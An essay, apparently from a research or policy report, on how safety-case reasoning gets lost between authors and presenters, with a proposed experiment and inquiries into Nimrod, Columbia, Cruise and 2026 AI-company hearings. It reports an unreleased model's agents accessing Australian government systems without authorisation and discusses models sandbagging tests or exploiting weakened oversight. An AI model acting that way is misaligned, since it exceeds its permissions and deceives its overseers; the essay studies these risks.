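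These results have several limitations. There was no list of real faults to compare the reviews with, so one co-author rated them by judgement after agreeing on guidelines with a senior colleague. The diagrams had between 24 and 76 elements, whereas a real safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. Developers have also released much stronger models since. It would be worth repeating the study with a current model, and with presenters as the judges, to measure again the gap between how informative a review seems and how useful it is.

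### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers could test this directly by asking authors and presenters the same questions about the same safety case and comparing their answers. Such a test wouldn't be very hard to design.

The researchers would need several safety cases, with two authors for each. People who had no part in writing a case would get it some days before a mock hearing, along with the usual briefing. Half of them, chosen at random, would also get the practice the researchers wanted to test, such as a one-page list of the assumptions the case depends on. Both halves must have the same amount of time to prepare, because otherwise an apparent benefit of the list might come only from extra time with the case.

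At the hearing, everyone would answer twelve questions they hadn't seen before, four each on the scope of the claim, the evidence it depends on and the defeaters. These are the three parts of the test for surviving reasoning that a grader can score most easily, and because the questions are new, they also cover the fourth. Whoever writes the questions shouldn't have seen the one-page list, because they would then tend to ask questions it already answers. Some of the questions for model M might look like this.

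| Question | What it tests | An answer with full marks | An answer with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What if a customer lets M try 400 times?" | Scope | "Our test can't exclude a success rate of up to about 7% per attempt, so M might well get in." | "It failed every time we tried it." |
| "Would this be true of a hospital's network?" | Scope | "Only if the hospital is at least as hard to break into as our practice networks. We didn't look at hospitals." | "Yes, M can't break into networks." |
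| "Which piece of evidence could you least afford to lose?" | Load-bearing evidence | "The comparison between practice and real networks, because without it the 40 failures tell you only about our own tests." | A list of everything the company does for safety |
| "Another company's model failed its tests on purpose. Could yours have?" | Defeaters | "If it had, our conclusion wouldn't hold, and the case doesn't rule it out." | "Our researchers looked into this very carefully." |

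An author would quickly see that a model that succeeds once in fifty tries could easily fail all 40 attempts but would average eight successes in 400. A presenter who knows only that M failed all 40 attempts might think that more attempts make no difference, and so get the first question wrong.

Two graders would score written transcripts without knowing who gave each answer. They would first need to practise on a shared batch of answers, because two competent people can judge the same argument differently, as Greenwell's two readers did. Authors might give themselves away with phrases like "when we ran that test", so someone would have to edit these out. After scoring, the graders should guess which answers came from authors. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

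Each answer should get two marks, one for agreeing with the authors and one for being correct, because a presenter may faithfully repeat an author's mistake. Having two authors per case also shows how much authors agree with each other, which is the most agreement that can fairly be expected from a presenter. The graders should count overconfident answers separately from "I don't know", because of Holloway's question about which kind of error is worse. At a real hearing, a presenter who says she'll have to check with the research team does much less damage than one who gives a wrong assurance.

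### How many people it would take

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100, presenters with the usual briefing average 60, and their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Suppose also that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 10 points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 10² ≈ 63.

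Eight safety cases would be enough, each with sixteen presenters, eight with the practice and eight without. That makes 128 presenters, 64 in each group.

The same experiment would measure how much reasoning is lost with the usual briefing, by comparing the 16 authors (two for each of eight cases) with the 64 presenters who had only that briefing. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/16 + 1/64), or about 5.6 points, so the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 16 points. It would probably detect a gap of 20 points, such as authors averaging 80 and presenters 60, but would probably miss a gap of 5 points.

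The standard deviation of 20 is a guess, and the required group size depends heavily on it. Each group would need 16 people if the standard deviation were 10, and 142 if it were 30. A small pilot with one or two cases would be worth running just to estimate the standard deviation.

The experiment can be smaller because chance decides the group for each presenter rather than for each case. If the researchers instead gave the practice to everybody working on some cases and to nobody working on others, they would need more people, because some cases are harder to explain and presenters of the same case would tend to get similar scores. With eight presenters per case and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their scores, each group would have to be 1.7 times as large, or about 107 people. The experiment would then need around 27 cases, about twice the number of documents on Feakins and colleagues'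 list.

The results could also replace the invented 0.9 chance that an assumption survives a handoff. If each case had ten assumptions, 64 presenters would provide 640 observations. If losses were independent, an estimated survival rate of 90% would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If each presenter either kept all ten assumptions or lost them all, there would be only 64 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 3.8 points. The researchers could see which pattern was closer by counting how many assumptions each presenter kept.

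To study longer routes, each presenter could write a briefing for the next, and only the last would appear at the hearing. Each chain would then count as one observation. With three people per chain and 63 chains in each of two groups, the study would need 378 people, so it would make sense to run the single-handoff study first.

The single-handoff version isn't especially labor-intensive. If each presenter spends a day on it, each author half a day, and both graders an hour on each of the 144 transcripts, the total is about 170 working days, roughly twice the four person-months that the reviewers spent on DeepMind's one safety case.

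Finding the right people would be harder. Few executives will give up a day to have their answers graded, and companies may not want a record of how badly their witnesses did. The researchers would probably have to use stand-ins, such as policy analysts and lawyers who don't work for the developer. Stand-ins don't have their careers at stake, so they may admit ignorance more readily than a real witness would. Published cases have a drawback too, because a diligent presenter could look up the criticism of them. New cases written for the experiment would avoid this, but they would be shorter and tidier than real ones.

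New cases would also let the researchers plant a flaw, for example by leaving out the comparison between practice networks and real ones. They could then test whether newcomers find gaps that the author can't see, by counting how many presenters notice the flaw and ask about it before the hearing. If 10% of presenters notice it with the usual briefing and 30% with the practice, 59 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the 128 presenters would be enough for this test too.

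## Inquiries and testimony about presenters who did not hold the full reasoning

Until somebody runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from investigations after disasters. Investigators can get drafts, emails and minutes that ordinary readers never see, question the people involved, and trace safety reasoning from the engineers to the people who relied on it. The loss of a British military aircraft, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and a crash involving a driverless taxi all led to such investigations. There is much less material on AI companies, mainly a parliamentary hearing and a resignation essay, both from October 2026.

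### Nimrod: a safety case its reviewers hadn't read

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had touched something very hot in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew couldn't reach.

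The Nimrod's safety case was finished the year before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister the government appointed to investigate, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

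When BAE handed over its part in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified", with no severity rating. For many of them, BAE's engineers had only vaguely recommended more work. Hazard H73, which was both open and unclassified, was the risk of fire around the hot-air pipes that Haddon-Cave later blamed for the accident.

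According to Haddon-Cave, BAE's representatives gave the impression at the handover meetings that the work was complete, and deliberately didn't disclose how much was unfinished. The ministry's team hadn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone to the crucial meeting without briefing him properly, and later endorsed the work although nobody at QinetiQ had read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

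In the invented chain for model M, the assumptions disappear from the text. BAE's written reports, by contrast, included the open hazards the whole time, but the listeners had no reason to look. A spot check would probably have revealed some of them. If 40% of the hazards on a long list are open, a reviewer who looks up five at random has about an 8% chance of finding no open ones (0.6^5 ≈ 0.078).

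Nobody had properly analysed H73, though, so in that case there was no reasoning to lose in the handoff. If the handover had been honest, the ministry would have known that it still had work to do, but it might have done that work badly anyway, since the rating it did give H73 was wrong.

Haddon-Cave also found causes that had little to do with how anyone presented the case. The dangerous layout dated from the aircraft's original design and from changes made around 1979 and 1989. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod, which he thought should have been a "wake up call". Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Even a presenter who understood the case perfectly would have had to overcome that assumption. Haddon-Cave also thought that years of cuts and reorganisation had distracted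 the ministry from airworthiness.

He wanted future cases to follow six principles, which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists as succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He included "home-grown" because the ministry habitually paid outsiders to write its safety cases. A team that has written its own case knows which hazards are still open and doesn't depend on a contractor to tell it about them at a meeting. British nuclear rules also make the operator responsible for its own case. He intended "succinct" and "document-lite" to produce documents that busy people would read.

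The defence secretary accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to UK MAA (2014), a set of slides from the Military Aviation Authority, which Britain created after the review. He rejected the proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", the decision that Feakins and colleagues cite.

The two principles on ownership and brevity are plausible, but they are one investigator's judgement after one accident. Haddon-Cave didn't test whether people understood cases written in-house better than outsourced ones. Even under these principles, a company that writes its own case can have separate authors and presenters, as AI developers do, and a shorter document has less room for the conditions on its conclusion.

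### Columbia: how engineers' doubts reached the managers

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Sixteen days earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. Engineers on the ground had spent most of the flight trying to work out how bad the damage was.

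The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) follows an analysis of possible debris damage through NASA in unusual detail, because the board had the emails, the slides and a record of what people said in the meetings. A team of engineers from NASA and its contractors relied partly on Crater, a formula for predicting how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers had reason to doubt this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests and ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile.

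One handoff had already taken place by then, as Boeing was moving this kind of work from California to Houston. The Houston engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and didn't consult the more experienced people in California who had previously done these analyses. This resembles Naur's compiler story, because the engineer had the formula and could have asked the people who understood it.

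On 24 January the engineers presented their results to the manager of the room where NASA evaluated problems during the flight. He then summarised them aloud for the Mission Management Team, the senior managers who decided what to do, but the finding they heard differed from the one the engineers had presented.

| Stage | The finding at that stage |
|---|---|
| Output of Crater | The damage could go right through the tile |
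| Title of a Boeing slide | "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" |
| Last line of the same slide | The foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests |
| Spoken summary to the senior managers | Tile damage could be significant, but there was no sign that heat would burn through; much was uncertain |
| What their chair took from it | No catastrophic damage, perhaps some tiles to replace after landing |

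The foam was therefore 640 times as large as the pieces in the tests. This undercuts the title, because evidence that Crater was too pessimistic about small pieces is only weak evidence about one that big. A manager who read only the title would have thought the tests were good evidence about the foam.

Edward Tufte, known for his work on the visual display of information, made this slide famous as an example of how PowerPoint damages technical reasoning. His *Columbia Accident Investigation Board: The Boeing PowerPoint Slide* (2003) drew attention to the page where the board reproduced and annotated it. He criticised the slide's reassuring title, the deep levels of bullet points that pushed the crucial comparison to the bottom, and the word "significant", which the engineers used in several senses without a number. The board largely agreed, and thought a senior manager could easily read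 the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. Its members had expected technical reports and were surprised that NASA officials kept giving them slides, even during the investigation.

The man who briefed the managers mentioned the uncertainty but didn't explain how large it was or what it depended on. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Findings*, neither he nor the senior managers ever got a full account of the engineers' assumptions. A busy listener learns almost nothing from "There's a lot of uncertainty," because that is true of nearly every analysis. Saying "The foam was 640 times bigger than anything we tested" takes no longer and gives the listener an obvious question to ask.

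The slide's importance is easy to overstate, however. The senior managers heard about the analysis mainly from the spoken summary, so the slide's layout mattered only through its effect on the man who gave that summary. The slide was also about tiles, whereas the foam had made a hole in the reinforced carbon on the front edge of the wing. Months later, the board showed that this was possible by firing foam at a real panel, which left a hole about 16 inches across. A clear slide about tiles would still have concerned the wrong part of the wing, although it might have made the managers more worried about a piece of foam that size.

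The managers had also mostly made up their minds. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's management had come to regard such strikes as a maintenance problem to fix between flights. The engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which could have replaced some of their guesses with facts. The board counted three requests for images by engineers or managers, and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. The managers turned the requests down before they heard the results of the analysis. In effect, they wanted proof that the shuttle was in danger, which the engineers couldn't provide without the photographs.

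Tufte's critique and the board's wider explanation are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. NASA needed better documents if the slide was the main problem, but these would have helped only a little if the main problem was the managers' habits. The board judged overall that NASA's management of the shuttle programme was as much a cause of the accident as the foam. The slide is probably best seen as one case of a doubt being weakened in an organisation where such doubts already had little influence.

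### Cruise: presenters who knew and didn't say

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how its staff had explained the crash to the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). By the morning after the crash, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to software engineer Dan Luu's detailed notes on the firm's report.

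The staff who met regulators and city officials that day planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself", and answer the questions they expected officials to ask. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, according to the findings Cruise published, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

Cruise's plan depended on the audience noticing the most important fact and asking about it, as Kuramitsu's project had depended on the teacher to speak up. An official whose video froze couldn't notice it, and even one who saw the whole video might have been watching the first collision. If staff had stated the fact aloud, officials would have learned it even with a poor internet connection.

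Cruise knew the fact that mattered, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain what happened. It is harder to tell whether its staff communicated badly or held something back. Quinn Emanuel didn't conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). But the firm described Cruise's approach to its regulators as "passive, nontransparent" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) and said that the company had misunderstood what regulators need to know and when.

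Cruise's dealings with the press look more like withholding. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting early reports that their car, not the other driver's, had caused the accident. They had a point about the first collision, but according to IoT World Today's account of the findings, this preoccupation led the company to give the media and the public selective and incomplete information. Cruise showed journalists a video that left out the dragging.

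The later legal outcome makes the law firm's distinction harder to accept as final. In November 2024 federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and would avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms of the agreement.

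Cruise had paid Quinn Emanuel for its report, and the interviews Rogerson mentions were with Cruise staff, so the firm was better placed to find out what the staff had intended than what the officials had seen. It may still have been right about the meetings, since a bad connection is an accident. Omitting the worst fact from a written report is harder to explain that way, because somebody has to write and submit the report.

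California had acted much sooner, suspending Cruise's permit for driverless operation three weeks after the crash. In a filing about the law firm's report, Cruise (2024) told the state's utilities commission that it had offered to settle the commission's proceedings. The company eventually paid $112,500 in those proceedings. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA another $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

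Training would have helped with the meetings. A presenter who had practised with a sceptical colleague would probably have been asked "What happened after it stopped?" and learned to cover it without being prompted. But training wouldn't have helped much with the press video or the written report. If a company prefers an incomplete account, training may just make its presenters better at giving it.

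### OpenAI at an Australian hearing

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had revealed that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, including that of Medicare, the national health insurance system.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that an unreleased model obtained non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June. OpenAI learnt of this in August, while reviewing incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. It didn't tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, when it wrote to a publicly listed email address. OpenAI says the model didn't access any personal health records.

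Kwon apologised for the access and the delay. He said the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reported that the company admitted its first responses "fell short". OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately in future, give them regular updates and monitor its training more closely.

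A presenter who gives an early account based on partial information also has to explain which parts may change, and come back when they do. When Kwon spoke, OpenAI was still going through its agents' activity back to November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions that the company had already had to tell the government about a sixth site. If a senator had asked whether there were any more, the only accurate answer would have been that nobody knew yet.

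At the same hearing, Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. As with M's 40 attempts, the reassurance this gives depends on how thorough the search was. A committee member would want to know how many transcripts Anthropic checked and whether its method would have caught an intrusion like the one at Medicare.

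Kwon's prepared apology exists in two versions. In the opening statement that OpenAI released, which Bot Mutiny quotes, he said that the company "should have handled our response better". The Straits Times reported that he said it should have handled its "responsibilities" better. The difference affects how much he admitted, because "response" covers what OpenAI did after it found the problem, whereas "responsibilities" could include the decision to run the tests at all. Kwon may have departed from his text, or the reporter may have misheard him.

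The hearing doesn't show whether Kwon could have defended a safety case. He had come to account for an incident, and the committee had no safety case to examine. Press accounts concentrate on the apology and the delay, so it's hard to tell how well he understood the technical details. The Straits Times discussed whether he was the right witness, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declined to attend, but it judged Kwon by his seniority and public profile. For a technical question, it would have mattered more whether he had spoken to the people who ran the tests.

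### David Robinson, who oversaw the public reports

Three days before the hearing, The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* gives his title as Safety Transparency Lead, and Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his team as a conduit between the people who built the models and the interested public.

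Robinson criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this had worked well for chatbots but that agents which act in the world need far more rigour. He wants AI companies to have the kind of redundancy found in airlines, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

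An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. OpenAI did pause training several times in 2026, which partly supports the reply. But the reply is about how fast OpenAI moves, and only indirectly addresses whether people there take enough care at that speed.

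Robinson's testimony shows that someone can oversee a company's safety reports while doubting that the company is careful enough. A system card has no obvious place for that doubt, which resembles the concern about safety culture in one of the counter-cases against DeepMind. In the passages that journalists quoted, Robinson didn't claim that the safety reports misrepresented the tests, so his testimony isn't evidence that reasoning was lost between the researchers and the published text.

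There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on him. He is one former employee explaining why he left, and others in the same job might have seen it differently. Talking Points Memo also suspected that he had absorbed some of the company's assumptions, as almost anyone would in three years. The second problem applies to every presenter who spends enough time with the authors to understand their case.

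His comparison with aviation also needs care. The Nimrod's safety case involved a contractor, an independent adviser and a ministry, but it failed partly because the adviser and the ministry relied on work they hadn't checked. Extra reviewers reduce the risk only if they check the work themselves. If three reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious gap, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2^3 = 0.008), but it stays at 20% if two of them simply trust the first.

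News reports also relayed Robinson's Atlantic essay to most people, and those reports differ on some basic points.

| Point | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson's profession | An "engineer", in a headline in The Straits Times | Neither a data scientist nor a programmer, according to Talking Points Memo |
| His part in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Led the drafting, according to The Straits Times | Helped draft it, according to The Business Times |
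| Whether he discussed regulation | AI "should be regulated like nuclear power plants", in Engadget's headline | He didn't talk about rules and regulations, according to Tom's Hardware |

The Straits Times article is *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, and the Engadget article is *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Some of the differences have innocent explanations. Robinson told WBOI that government could make redundancy "an expectation", so he seems to favour some public rules, regardless of what he wrote in the essay. Still, a legislator who had read only one of these articles might think that an engineer had testified about systems he built, when Robinson's expertise was in explaining other people's work. That affects how much weight to give his technical claims, such as his warning that models may behave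 differently when they recognise a test.

### What disasters leave out

Investigators explain in detail how a particular failure happened, which no survey or laboratory experiment can do. But they can't tell us how often handoffs fail, or even whether a lost caveat usually makes an accident more likely, because they are appointed only after something has gone wrong.

Lost caveats can turn up in a larger share of disasters when they don't affect the risk than when they do. Suppose 1,000 projects each have a safety case, and half of the presenters lose an important caveat. If losing it raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 3%, we should expect 15 disasters among the projects that lost the caveat and 5 among the others, so investigators would find a lost caveat in 75% of the disasters. Now suppose that 900 of the projects lose a caveat, but the risk is 1% whether or not they do. We should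 expect about 10 disasters, and investigators would find a lost caveat in about 90% of them.

To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to count the caveats lost in projects that went well. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are useful here because no disaster prompted them, but companies that invite reviewers are not a random sample either.

What investigators find also depends on what they were asked to look for. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* records that Haddon-Cave's instructions included assessing where responsibility lay. He criticised ten people by name. The Columbia board widened its own mandate to cover NASA's history, budgets and organisation, and it put as much weight on these as on the foam. Quinn Emanuel's client was Cruise, the company under investigation. The three reports are therefore not enough to conclude that individuals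 mattered more in the Nimrod case, or that budgets mattered less at Cruise.

Hindsight causes a further problem, because investigators always know the outcome. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an unfamiliar historical event and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told the actual outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

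NASA managers had seen foam come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, and every one of those shuttles had returned safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated this history as a sign that NASA had grown used to a danger, and it was probably right. But to a manager in January 2003, the foam loss that worried the engineers would have looked like the earlier ones.

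The same goes for H73, which anyone who reads the story of the Nimrod now knows to look for. In 2004 it was one of dozens of open hazards, most of which never hurt anybody, and even a conscientious official who had read the whole list might have started with a different one. Haddon-Cave's criticism would still stand in that case, because leaving so many hazards open was a failure whichever one caused the fire. His further claim, that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident, is harder to check. One way to test it would be to give BAE's reports to engineers who have never heard of XV230 and ask which hazards they would fix first.

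## Documentation that lets someone else defend the case

A presenter can't always go back and ask the author. By early October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a colleague who has to defend a case from that programme may now have only the documents to work from.

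Several kinds of record could help someone defend a case they didn't write, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them improves a presenter's answers. Most of the evidence comes from reviewers describing what they couldn't do because a record was missing. This evidence is more useful for identifying gaps than for estimating how much a presenter would gain if the author filled them.

### What the case is for and what it covers

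A statement of purpose, the shortest of these records, names the decision that the case supports and the risks that it covers, so that a presenter doesn't use the case to answer a question its author never considered. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask for both, and find out how the case fits with the developer's other cases. DeepMind's safety framework sorts risks into misuse, AI research and misalignment, but a risk can combine two of these, as when somebody misuses a scheming model. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant to cover that combination. If two presenters were defending separate cases, each could easily assume that the other's case covered it.

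Writing the statement might take an hour. The bigger drawback is that the company can't write "this case supports the release of M" and later describe the same document as exploratory research.

The author should also describe the system and its setting. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers usually draw a boundary around the parts of the world they take responsibility for, then state the conditions outside it under which they claim the system is safe. If they draw the boundary too tightly, nobody deals with the risks from whatever they left out, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. Long adds that engineers usually consider intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. The invented case for M has to include them, because a customer might want M to break into a network.

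DeepMind's reviewers wanted the authors' mental picture of the system, even if the authors had never drawn it. They also wanted to know who would use the model, for what, and who would oversee it, which affects how much evidence is enough. The reviewers borrowed a scale from the car industry that combines the severity of a possible harm, people's exposure to it and how well somebody could control the situation. Exposure could be high if all of Google used the model, including in products such as Search and Android. A presenter who doesn't know the setting can't say whether the tests were thorough enough. A description of the system and its setting takes longer to write than the statement of purpose, and somebody has to update it whenever engineers add a tool.

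A case should include expiry conditions so that a presenter knows when to stop using it. A date alone isn't enough. The reviewers noticed that DeepMind's safety argument relies on its models lacking situational awareness and stealth, yet the company is working to develop situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth because they make a model more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

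The expiry conditions should cover people as well as the model. The reviewers describe how harm could arise if one model, or the staff's growing reliance on it, weakens the company's safeguards and a later model exploits this. The later model could get the same test scores as the earlier one and still be more dangerous, because fewer people are checking its work. However, a case may expire at a bad time for the company, which gives the team writing it a reason to keep the conditions vague.

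### Assumptions and load-bearing evidence

An assumption register lists each assumption, what anyone did to check it, and what follows if it is false. It guards against the first loss in the invented chain for M, where an editor cut the conditions from the finding. It also makes later omissions visible. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 did not include an assumption about other AI developers that an earlier report had stated. If the assumption had been in a register, someone would have had to delete it and could have given a reason.

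Suppose M's testers made five attempts at each of eight practice networks. The original case states three assumptions, but an author who fills in the register would find at least two more. The 7% figure depends on the attempts being independent, and the whole argument depends on the practice networks being no harder to break into than real ones.

| Assumption | What anyone did to check it | If it is false |
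|---|---|---|
| The testers used strong prompting and tools | A second team spent a week trying to improve them and failed | M may be more capable than the test suggested |
| Customers get the same tools as the testers | An engineer compared the two lists on release day | The case doesn't cover customers with other tools |
| Nobody fine-tunes M | An engineer confirmed that the interface doesn't allow it | The case no longer applies |
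| The 40 attempts were independent | Nothing | The upper limit on M's success rate could be about 31%, not 7% |
| The practice networks are no harder to break into than real ones | Two security engineers compared them with twelve real networks | The 40 failures tell us little about real networks |

The 31% comes from the worst case, in which all five attempts at a network always end the same way. The testers would then have only eight independent results, and 1 − 0.05^(1/8) is about 0.31. "Nothing" may be the most useful entry in the table, because it shows presenters that they shouldn't quote the 7% without explaining the assumptions behind it.

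The author should then label each item that would invalidate the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. METR couldn't tell which of Anthropic's three reasons for trusting Opus 4's written reasoning mattered most, and labels would have made this clear. Labeling takes some thought when an argument has alternative branches. DeepMind's argument required its model to lack only one of two abilities, so the conclusion would have held even if one set of tests had been discarded. It would not have held if the model had failed both sets on purpose. The label therefore belongs on the assumption that the model didn't do this, not on either set of tests.

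Labels take little time, but a cautious author may put them on everything, which leaves the presenter where she started.

### Doubts and what became of them

DeepMind had already raised half of the 20 defeaters on its reviewers' list, but a reader couldn't find out why it had accepted them. A list of defeaters with the status of each would fill that gap. Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, includes a procedure for producing such a list. DeepMind's reviewers used it, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had used it earlier in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a paper about a template for a cyber inability case.

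The method has three stages. The team writing the case first builds the positive case, checking that the argument is logically sound and that the evidence carries enough weight. They then look for defeaters, preferably with help from people assigned to find flaws. If a defeater is justified, they try to change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. Finally, they must judge whether the risk from each doubt they couldn't remove, known as a residual doubt, is acceptable, and record that judgement.

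Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. In M's case, nobody has ruled out that the model recognised the tests and failed on purpose. That possibility is credible and, if true, would overturn the conclusion, so the case isn't finished by this standard. The company might still decide to release M, but the presenter should then tell the committee that the company accepted an open risk, and who accepted it.

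The list could label each defeater as refuted, fixed, accepted or open. DeepMind's reviewers also marked their defeaters on its diagram, so that a reader could see which claim each one threatened. Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters by their effect on confidence in the main claim, their effect on the logic of the argument, the chance that they are right and the work needed to resolve them. Authors can use the ranking to decide what to fix first. A presenter with a day to prepare could ignore the work needed and use the other three factors to decide which defeaters to study.

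The main drawback of keeping a list of open doubts is probably legal. An opposing lawyer would want the list, and a company facing a lawsuit may prefer that nobody write one. But the committee will get a worse answer if the presenter first hears of a doubt at the hearing.

### How sure the author is

A confidence statement records how strongly the author believes the claim, which is separate from how strong the claim is. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can choose between a strong claim, such as that there is no cyber risk, and a weaker one about the probability of a certain amount of damage. The author may well be more confident in the weaker claim. A presenter who strengthens the claim but keeps the original confidence level overstates the case.

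The 95% in M's result needs this kind of explanation because it accounts only for chance in the 40 attempts. If the author is 80% sure that the practice networks are no harder than real ones, the case can't justify 95% confidence about real networks.

To estimate confidence in a whole argument, Barrett and colleagues tried two of Assurance 2.0's methods on a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true. One method multiplies the confidence in each part, and the other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. With either method, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% confidence in every part, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95 and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. With 90% confidence in each part, multiplying gives 48% overall and adding the doubts gives 30%. The second figure is lower because it is a worst case that holds even if the parts aren't independent.

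The team thinks authors would struggle to justify 99.3% confidence in judgements about uncertain future events, and expects a complete safety case to be even harder to justify. Separate arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence than a structure where every part has to hold. The team still recommends assessing confidence, because the attempt improves the safety case.

It also proposes having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which experts make estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. This would let outsiders reproduce an estimate, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. The four models that Yu and colleagues tested as reviewers hardly agreed about the same safety cases, so the results may depend a good deal on which models take part.

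Frontier AI has no standard for how much work is enough at a given level of risk, as car making does, so a presenter has to give the developer's reasons for stopping where it did. Barrett and colleagues advise showing confidence to executives visually where possible, because executives may have little technical background. A chart could show an executive where most of the doubt lies, but she would still need a sentence explaining each part in case somebody asked her why. For M, an honest statement would probably give a number for luck and describe the comparison of networks only in words.

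### Links and marked redactions

Every factual sentence in a derived document could link to the claim it came from. If an executive shortened "failed all 40 attempts" to "was unable", she and later readers could then check the original wording. A link might also have exposed the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's risk report, if it had led to the survey records rather than another summary.

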